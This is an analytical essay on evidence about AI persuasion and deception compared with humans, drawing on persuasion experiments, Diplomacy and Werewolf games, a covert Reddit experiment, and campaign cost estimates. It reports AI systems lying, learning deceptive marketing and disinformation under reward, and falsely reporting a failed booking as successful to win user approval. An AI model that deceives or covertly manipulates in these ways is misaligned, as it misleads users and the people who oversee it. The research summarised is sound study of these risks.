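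A tie also shows only how well these models did, and there are reasons to think they could do better under the same limits. They were told to concentrate on facts, which had worked in long replies, but a different approach might suit a 55-word message. The AI could write its reply almost at once, so a developer could use the 92-second delay to have the model draft a dozen replies and let a reward model choose the best. In the 2025 experiments, that method helped small open models a lot but heavily trained commercial models only slightly, so the gain might be modest. Nobody has tried training a model specifically to win under these limits.

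Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits on the AI's speed and message length "artificial constraints" and the overall results "definitive". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models were the strongest persuaders in the study, but he is right about the limits. A campaign or a fraudster has no reason to make an AI wait a minute and a half and then send two sentences. Even if a good debater could have written every sentence the AI writes, no debater can research and write 300 relevant words while the listener waits. A human-level cap on the quality of each message therefore doesn't cap the AI's persuasiveness over a whole conversation at human level.

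How much the AI gains from its speed depends on the channel. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters wrote. On the telephone, an AI would need about two minutes to say 294 words at a pace the listener could follow, as would a human. Its speed advantage should therefore be much smaller, although it could still recall more facts without preparation. The advantage may also be smaller in text messages and short social media posts, where few people would read 300 words.

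The chat website also slowed the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste in prepared answers, and a human with a good library of them might recover part of the AI's lead.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, which came a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Even if they had disappeared completely, the AI's lead after ten months would be less than 2 points.

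A median of four and a half months later, participants in the donation experiment got another £1 bonus and another chance to give some of it away. The original conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

Some effects of AI conversations may fade more slowly. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The study didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders. Its follow-up was also much earlier, so both findings could be right even if the effects fade at the same rate.

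Fading limits how much a single conversation can change someone's political views. It matters much less when the persuader needs only one decision. A fraud victim who transfers her savings has lost them even if she recognizes the fraud a few days later, and a voter who changes her mind after election day can't take back her vote. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

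### Paid strangers in a text chat

The persuaders in the British experiments were all strangers to the listeners, who were all paid. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. For example, a daughter who asks her father to stop driving has a relationship with him that neither an AI nor a debating champion can build in 14 minutes.

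Participants were paid to listen, so every persuader had an attentive audience. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention in the first place. His objection concerns how much influence AI will have, and it has little effect on the comparison of skill because the human persuaders had the same paid listeners. It would affect the comparison if people are better than AI at starting a conversation with someone who would rather be left alone. Street canvassers do that all day, but they had no chance to do it in the experiment.

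The choice of experts also matters. Competitive debaters train to assemble facts quickly and argue for whichever side they are assigned, so they were sensible opponents for an AI that persuades with facts. The study did not include salespeople, politicians, negotiators or professional swindlers, who may rely more on timing, charm or pressure. The canvassers were the closest substitute, but they normally use voice and body language. Hackenburg and colleagues note that humans may do better face to face, but they also cite large studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which careful listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

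The evidence on experts also comes from a small circle of researchers. Kobi Hackenburg co-wrote the consultant study, the Oxford-style debate study and the British experiments. Comparisons with ordinary people have more independent support. For example, Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in back-and-forth exchanges, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Other teams can check the British analysis because its data and code are public, but they cannot read most of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not share transcripts with outsiders because they often contain personal data, and because transcripts labelled with their effect on the listener could help someone train a more persuasive model.

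Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in these experiments, but still places its overall persuasive ability between the median person's and the median professional's. His main reason is that AI persuasion seems to have affected the world less than he would expect from professional-level skill. His ranking also covers much more than conversation, including building relationships, capturing attention, and inventing ideologies and religions. A system could easily be superhuman at a 14-minute text chat and mediocre at most of these other skills. The apparent shortfall in effects is weaker evidence about skill, since it could also mean that few people have yet used AI to persuade on a large scale, or that those who have did not disclose it.

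The closest thing to a test outside the laboratory took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post there, and according to Linch, its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for how often they changed people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had put GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the forum at about the 78th percentile of human arguments.

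These users were unpaid and had chosen to be there, so the result partly answers the objection about artificial settings. It is less useful as a measure of skill at arguing, because the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and those lies may explain some of their success.

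## Whether AI deceives better than people do

Skill at lying is separate from skill at arguing. A debater can shift a listener's opinion using only true facts, and someone who bluffs well may be unable to argue a case. An AI could therefore be better than people at one and worse at the other. Measuring deception requires a listener who wants to know the truth, and either a task with a known right answer or a secret to keep.

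### How well people lie

Lying is easy because people are poor at spotting it. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

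Listeners believed 53% of lies and 61% of truths, so lying made an ordinary speaker only 8 percentage points less likely to be believed. That leaves a more skilled liar little to gain in this kind of test. Even if lies sounded exactly like true statements, listeners would believe only 61% of them. To do better, a liar would have to sound more honest than honest people do. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewriting lies so that a lie-detecting program classified them as true, but people were better at rewriting truths so that it classified them as lies.

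Listeners are bad at detecting lies partly because they initially assume that others are honest. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly avoided becoming victims, describes this assumption as sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that the best judges reached about 75% accuracy, no higher than lucky guessing would have produced, and that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

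It is less clear whether some people are much better liars than others. *In their own words* describes a small number of deceivers as convincing liars. But *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analysed more than 45,000 judgments, with several messages from each speaker, and did not support the claim that judges' accuracy depends on who is speaking. Success may depend more on the particular lie than on the liar, at least when strangers judge short statements.

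A model that only copied ordinary people's lies would therefore fool strangers about half the time. These experiments leave out much of what a swindler does, such as choosing which lie to tell and keeping the story consistent for weeks. A better liar would have more opportunity to outperform others at those tasks.

### Steering people towards wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared honest and dishonest persuasion in the same experiment. The researchers recruited 888 people online to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others took it while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, or one of 354 human persuaders, also recruited online. The human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer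 they were pushing.

For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's advice might not help.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when steered towards the right answer | Correct answers when steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
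| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's dishonest advice lowered quiz takers' scores by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans' did. Its honest advice raised scores by 12 points, compared with 8 for the humans'. Claude's lead was larger when it was misleading people, but the quiz may exaggerate that difference, because someone who scores 70% alone can gain only 30 points but lose 70.

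A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model also from 2024. When DeepSeek pushed a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders on the same types of question. When it pushed the right answer, the figures were 91.9% and 89.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those in the first experiment, which weakens the comparison.

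The human persuaders were ordinary online participants, so beating them does not show that either model deceives better than a skilled liar. The models were also free to write more than the humans did, and Claude wrote about 70 words per question while the humans wrote about 14. Still, an exploratory analysis suggests that confident wording may have mattered more than length. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. This explanation is incomplete, since DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded less.

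The models' advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, while the humans' influence stayed level. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. That gap narrowed by about 1 point per question, and at that rate it would be about 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by the end.

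Quiz takers seem to have caught the models lying. From question to question, they became less willing to follow a model towards wrong answers, but not significantly less willing to follow it towards right ones. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

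This is good evidence that exposure can limit AI deception, but the study's design probably made the limit appear early. The models had to push the wrong answer about half the time, to someone paying close attention. A swindler free to choose when to lie could give good advice nine times and lie on the tenth.

### Cicero's broken promises

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, provides an older test of whether a model kept close to human play can deceive people. Its planner chooses moves, and a language model trained on human players' messages then writes messages to fit those moves.

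Peter Park and colleagues collected examples of Cicero's lies in a 2023 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the same waters, and told Germany once England believed it. Another time, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

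Wongkamjan and colleagues found Cicero less deceptive than its human opponents, as measured by broken promises. Across 24 games, 20 of which Cicero won, they used software to compare promised moves with actual ones. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as broken promises, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another. The human players also labelled 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them sent to Cicero.

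Both accounts can be true. The 0.76% comes to 53 messages, or about two per game, which is more than enough for a collection of examples. The software also looked only for broken promises about particular moves, so it would have missed the invented girlfriend or a false offer of alliance. And a broken promise isn't always a lie, because a player can make a promise sincerely and then change its plan.

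The measured difference between Cicero and people is also uncertain. When the software was checked, only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it missed nearly 30% of the real ones. Cicero's lower success rate at persuasion is stronger evidence that it was worse at influencing people, because the software detected persuasion more accurately.

Cicero could win without being a good liar because its victories depended mainly on strategy. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with random messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

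The human players were no better at spotting lies than people in the laboratory. They suspected 162 of one another's messages, but only 5 of those were lies, and they missed the other 40 lies that players admitted to. Their greater suspicion of Cicero therefore probably came more from how it sounded than from how often it lied.

### Games of hidden roles

More recent tests use Mafia and a similar game, Werewolf. In both games, a few players secretly belong to a team that kills the others one by one at night. During the day, everyone discusses who the killers might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. The killers have to lie convincingly to survive, and everyone else has to work out who is lying.

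AI systems have so far done about as well as people in these games. *Time to Talk* (2025) added a small Llama model to 21 games of Mafia with 64 human players. The model won about as often as the humans did, both as a killer and as a bystander. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Werewolf program that speaks through a video avatar. The program won 46.8% of its games, and the 16 human volunteers won 45.2%.

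*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) set a harder test, against 14 people who had each played Werewolf more than 1,000 times. A 72-billion-parameter model won 7 of 10 games when it played all the werewolves and 5 of 10 when it played all the villagers. In 30 more games, with people and models mixed on both teams, the model won about 62%, compared with a human average of 54%, and ranked fourth among all players.

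These results don't establish a lead for AI. A fair coin has about a 17% chance of landing heads at least seven times in ten flips. Win rates also combine skill at lying with skill at catching liars, and six of the 16 volunteers in the avatar experiment had never played Werewolf.

Preparation made a much bigger difference than whether the player was human. In the avatar experiment, a language model with only a simple set of instructions won 20.0% of its games, less than half the trained program's rate. In the games with experienced players, people judging whether a player was human or AI were right 76.6% of the time about GPT-4o but only 48.9% of the time about the trained model. The small Llama was easier to identify. *Time to Talk* reports that 59.6% of players identified it, when guessing among about seven other players would have been right only about 15% of the time. The paper nevertheless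 treats this result as a sign that players struggled. The model won as often as people did, even though most players could tell which player it was.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) tried to isolate deception from the rest of the game of Mafia. It compared 35 games that GPT-4o played against itself with 28 games between people. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript and named two suspects. It found at least one killer in 52.3% of its attempts on the AI games and 58.6% of its attempts on the human games. The paper concludes that language models deceive better than people. However, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and a language model judge may not notice what a person would. The AI players' messages were also much longer, at about 110 words each compared with about 6 for people.

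The evidence on impersonation, a different skill, is no firmer. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI and a friend of a real person each pretended to be that person, and judges took the AI for the real one in 7 of 10 games. When the AI instead faced one of the paper's authors playing himself or herself, it won 7 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

Games between models suggest that AI deception can be detected to some extent. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Given a single statement, five other language models distinguished ordinary werewolves from ordinary villagers 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results aren't directly comparable with people's 54% accuracy at detecting lies, because werewolves often say true things and the study had no human players.

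Without special training, models may also tend to avoid outright lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. The models mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of telling outright lies, and these answers brought them no consistent advantage.

The systems that have played Mafia and Werewolf against people ran on models from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. The older systems' results are therefore better treated as a minimum for AI's skill than as an estimate of what the best current models can do.

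### Deception that nobody demonstrated

Imitating human text gives a model the ability to lie, because the text contains many lies. Training that rewards results can then teach it to lie more often, or in situations where the people it copied would have been honest. This can happen unintentionally, because a reward for changing minds or pleasing users does not depend on whether the model told the truth.

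Suppose a fundraising model can choose among 25 claims about a charity, of which 5 are true and 20 are invented. If each claim is equally likely to be the most moving, there is an 80% chance that the most moving one is invented. A model that learns to use whichever claim raises the most money will then usually lie, even though nobody showed it how to lie or asked it to. Only donors who noticed the lies and gave less would discourage it.

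Listeners seem to do little to discourage deception. In the 2026 British experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people barely noticed false claims. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Their 2025 political experiments had already shown that the methods that made models more persuasive generally made their claims less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. A conversation with 25 claims at 62% accuracy would contain nine or ten false ones, compared with about two in a conversation with 10 claims at 78% accuracy.

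However, the number of true claims also rises in this comparison, from about 8 to between 15 and 16, so the false claims may not be what persuaded people. Some false claims may also have been mistakes by a model that had run out of good facts, which would mislead listeners without being deception in the strict sense.

El and Zou's experiments with simulated audiences provide more direct evidence that rewards can encourage deception. They trained models to sell products and to win votes. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception rose even when they instructed the models to stay truthful.

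Rewarding models for users' approval can have the same effect. Some of the models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users' feedback learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A user who believes the booking succeeded gives a better rating than one who is told it failed.

A model can learn concealment in hidden-role games from a reward for winning alone. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a model that learned Werewolf by playing every role against itself, with a reward that depended only on which team won. As a werewolf, it increasingly claimed to have a harmless village role. Werewolves who survived to the end did this in about 59% of their interactions, compared with 35% for those who left the game earlier. Using the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

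The model may not have invented this trick, since human players use it routinely and its pretraining text probably included descriptions of the game. Training with the reward made it use the trick more often, and that alone could make a model deceive better than the people it learned from.

*Multi-agent KTO* allows a comparison between imitation and training on results. One version of its Werewolf model only imitated expert human players. The researchers trained another version further on games against a variety of models, using several signs of good play, including the votes. If the other players voted someone out, the training generally treated that player's speech as poor. The further training raised the average win rate against other models from about 55% to 61%. When the further-trained version played the werewolves, GPT-4o's villagers also made more mistakes, such as poisoning one of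 their own side.

Training on results could also make a model more honest, if lying reduced its influence later. A model trained on its total success over all ten questions of a quiz might learn to avoid lies that would expose it. It might equally learn to build trust with honest answers and then lie on the question that mattered most.

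## Personalisation, repeated contact and large numbers of conversations

An AI with only human-level skill could still have more influence than any person if it knew more about each listener, kept talking to them for months, or talked to thousands of people at once. Researchers have tested personalisation many times but have almost never tested long-term contact. The main evidence on large numbers of conversations is about the cost of getting people to listen.

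### What knowing the listener adds

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the result most favourable to personalisation. In the study, 820 Americans held ten-minute online debates against either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, one side received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

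People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who lacked those details. If a human opponent would have brought a third of people closer to the other side, that increase would raise the share to about 48%. Without the personal details, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters who received the same details did not measurably benefit from them.

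These estimates are rough because most conditions had about 150 debates. The true value of the 81.7% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, so it is very uncertain how much the personal details contributed.

The much larger political experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2025 found a small benefit. They tried three methods:

1. They added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
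2. They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
3. They trained a reward model to use all of this information when it chose between replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling a model to concentrate on facts added about five times as much as personalisation. Argyle (2025) compared four types of persuasive AI and also found no evidence that tailoring messages to the recipient works much better than sending everyone the same message.

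Personal details may add so little because people reveal the most useful information themselves. A man who opposes a higher pension age will usually explain why in his first message, and a good reply will answer that reason whether or not the AI knows his age. The details seemed to matter more in the debates, possibly because each side had only an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, which gave GPT-4 less opportunity to learn about its opponent.

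### The covert experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers who posted on r/ChangeMyView also tested personalisation. The forum's users had not consented, and did not know that they were taking part in an experiment or that AI had written the comments. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls it unauthorised, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe it as a discontinued field experiment.

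The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the system wrote its comments. For personalised comments, one language model read the last 100 posts and comments by the person who had started the discussion, and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then wrote 16 draft replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. It wrote generic comments the same way, but without the profile. On this forum, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

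| Type of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained to imitate comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

The comparison between personalised and generic comments is fairly sound, because the software assigned posts to them at random. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from personalisation. Even the generic system had some information about its reader, who had just written a post giving an opinion and the reasons for it.

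The comparison with humans is much weaker. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans and AI. They filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might have lacked, and dropped posts that somebody later deleted. This left 478 of 1,061 posts, and people may be more likely to delete some kinds of discussion than others. The human figure also covers every direct reply to a post, including careless one-liners, while the AI sent only the best of 16 drafts. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from all 1,783 AI comments, a rate of 7.7%.

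Comparing the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year partly corrects for the one-liners. The personalised comments did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic comments were close behind. This comparison is better evidence of skill than the raw baseline, but the AI and the users still differed in which posts they answered.

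The third type of AI comment came from a version of GPT-4o trained to copy comments that had won deltas. It did only about half as well as the generic system. The generic system also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the choice of models may explain part of the gap. Still, copying successful human persuaders again did not produce the most persuasive model.

### Months of remembered conversation

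All of these trials gave the AI, at most, a short profile and some recent writing. A chatbot that someone uses every day could learn what worries them, whose advice they trust and which arguments have changed their mind before. If different approaches work on different people, a record of what has already worked on someone should be far more useful than their age or party, but a ten-minute debate can't test this.

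Some chatbots already remember past conversations, and this slightly changes what they tell people about politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an experiment in which 160 ChatGPT users put the same questions to their own accounts with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. A repeat after the election, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), found a lean of 0.08 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

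This audit shows that remembering past conversations can alter a chatbot's political answers, but it does not show that remembering makes the chatbot better at changing minds. ChatGPT was not trying to persuade anyone, its answers leaned towards what users already believed, and the researchers measured those answers rather than users' opinions.

Long contact could help or hurt a persuader. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them. But people in the ten-question quiz became less willing to follow an AI that had misled them, and over several months users would have many more chances to catch a dishonest chatbot.

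### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of long contact. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used the same chatbot without this modification, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

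Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. These percentage points come from a yes-or-no question, so they can't be compared directly with average shifts on a 0-to-100 scale.

The difference most likely arose because the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. People use chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan dinners, and may go weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If the covert group read only a tenth as much argument over eight weeks as the other group read in one sitting, the covert arguments were about as effective per word as the open ones. The effects of covert arguments from the first week also had longer to fade, since the open conversation came at the end.

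Openness itself is an unlikely explanation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling them that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but stopping it from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 British policies tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, when people saw a notice of its persuasive intent along with its exact instructions. The studies disagree about whether openness makes a chatbot less persuasive, but neither suggests that it would multiply a chatbot's influence.

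Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong objection to generalising from paid participants to everyone who uses a chatbot, but it is weaker when users bring up politics themselves. The first Princeton audit reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults, depending on the survey, have used AI for information about elections.

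It also applies less well to shopping, where the product is the topic from the start, so a shop's chatbot can promote a product in every conversation instead of waiting weeks for an opportunity. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book using a search engine or an AI agent, without telling them that a fifth of the products were sponsored.

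The trial also doesn't show what repeated, openly persuasive conversations would do. Suppose that each conversation moves a listener 10 points and that 40% of the effect survives a month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. With one conversation a month, the listener would be 10 points from their starting position after the first, 14 after the second, and never more than about 17. Regular contact would then sustain an effect that otherwise fades, but not increase it indefinitely. Even this may overstate the effect, because later conversations could not rely on the same arguments and the listener might stop turning up.

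A human persuader could follow the same schedule, and tiredness might not hinder them much. In the British experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people did not become less effective when they held several conversations in a row.

### A thousand copies need thousands of listeners

The 10,000 conversations of a canvasser's career add up to about 2,333 hours of talking. A thousand copies of an AI could hold them all in 2 hours and 20 minutes. They would cost $500 at about 5 cents per conversation, the cost of running the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested, though longer replies could cost more. A person paid £12 an hour, the rate for ordinary members of the public in the British experiments, would earn £28,000 for the same work.

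The copies save the persuader time, but the listeners still have to give 2,333 hours of attention in total. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit listeners with paid advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign would have to reach about 1.1 million people to get 10,000 conversations.

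Campaigns have had similar response rates with text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections and had more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or roughly one for every 86 texts. The AI had far more conversations than a canvasser has in a career, but most of its texts went to people who did not respond.

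If 5% of those 35,000 voters changed their minds, the firm gained 1,750 votes across its clients' contests, which would be very hard to see in election results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the superhuman persuasion seen in experiments has not carried over to the real world, since nobody can find it there. The firm's example weakens this argument, because the influence could be missing simply because too few people listened, even if the AI was skilled.

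### The cost of changing one mind

Chen and colleagues used their recruitment trials to estimate the cost of one additional supporter. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as human-made videos, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. Chen and colleagues treated the 5 points as a conversation's lasting effect and divided the cost of each conversation by that figure.

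| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment offered on Meta | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the advertisement, but the comparison strongly favours them. People watch an advertisement less carefully at home than in a paid survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. They acknowledge that assuming this for the chatbot could overstate its effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta did.

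With their other figures, the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the fraction of its effect that survives. The lowest answer gives $100, but the median gives about $7, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. The advertisement is cheaper once slightly more than 2% of its effect survives. It is therefore hard to conclude from these estimates that chatbots were a cheaper way to win votes in 2025.

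Newer models may have made chatbots more competitive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. If a conversation's lasting effect doubled, the cost per persuaded voter would halve.

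Cheaper computing would barely reduce the cost of a conversation, because the 5 cents for running the model was at most about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest was spent on attracting the listener. Replacing the AI with a person paid £12 an hour would add £2.80 to a 14-minute conversation, roughly doubling its cost. So when a campaign has to buy attention, even an AI that works a thousand times as fast as a person would only roughly halve the cost of each conversation.

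The number of people who can be recruited to talk to the chatbot is also limited. Chen and colleagues estimate that Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 additional votes if all of them talked to the chatbot. Showing the paid invitation on Meta to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and produce about 21,000 votes, even with the harshest discount.

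### Platforms, rivals and chatbots people already use

A persuader can use fake accounts to seek attention without paying for it. The Reddit experiment shows this can work on a small scale, since its accounts operated for four months and, according to the researchers, no user suspected that AI had written the comments. Large operations have had more trouble. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes three China-linked groups of accounts on X whose posts drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Successful campaigns may have gone unnoticed, however. Identity checks could make such campaigns even harder.

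Rival persuaders limit what a campaign can gain even when it reaches people. If both sides in an election use equally good AI on the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out, and whatever remains may fade before polling day. An advantage then depends on better models, more money or earlier access. This limit applies less to fraud, because a fraudster usually has no opponent arguing the other side.

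Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the AI could also gain influence, since they decide what positions their models argue for. These companies do not have to buy attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their chatbots every week. The eight-week trial is the best available guide to what such a company could achieve by secretly slanting its chatbot on one issue. A shift of 1 percentage point is tiny for any individual, but among 100 million users who opposed a policy, it would mean a million more supporters.

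## Whether human-level manipulation is enough for serious harm

People have talked one another into ruinous investments, mass suicide and dictatorship. These cases count against the fourth premise of the ceiling argument, that manipulation is dangerous only when it exceeds what people can do.

The case against the premise has four steps:

1. Some people have done grave harm largely by manipulating others.
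2. They did not do more because such people are rare, get tired, cost money and need accomplices.
3. An AI system with the same skill escapes those limits, because its operator can copy it and run it day and night.
4. An AI therefore only has to match these people to do as much harm as they did, and probably more.

The first two steps are claims about history. They are hard to check, because a manipulator's skill rarely works alone.

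### How much of the harm came from skill

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Madoff lied well for decades, but he also benefited from having chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, from rich clients who recommended him to their friends, and from other funds that passed him their customers' money. His employees faked trading records, and regulators failed to find the fraud despite repeated warnings. An AI that talked as well as Madoff would lack his reputation, but it could forge the paperwork much more cheaply.

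Madoff's case also fits the second step badly. His fraud ended because clients asked for about $7 billion that he did not have, not because he was tired or short of accomplices. A tireless AI running the same scheme would eventually have run out of money too.

The preacher Jim Jones persuaded hundreds of Americans to move to Jonestown, his settlement in the jungle of Guyana. More than 900 people died there in November 1978, most from poison. Jones needed great skill to get them there, but by the last day he was relying on much more than persuasion. The settlement was remote, armed guards surrounded his followers, and about a third of the dead were children.

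Romance-baiting scams are less famous, but they support the argument better. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims of these scams. Workers in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking, befriend strangers by text message for weeks or months. Their managers then press these strangers to invest in fake cryptocurrency platforms. Accounts linked to scams have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in four years.

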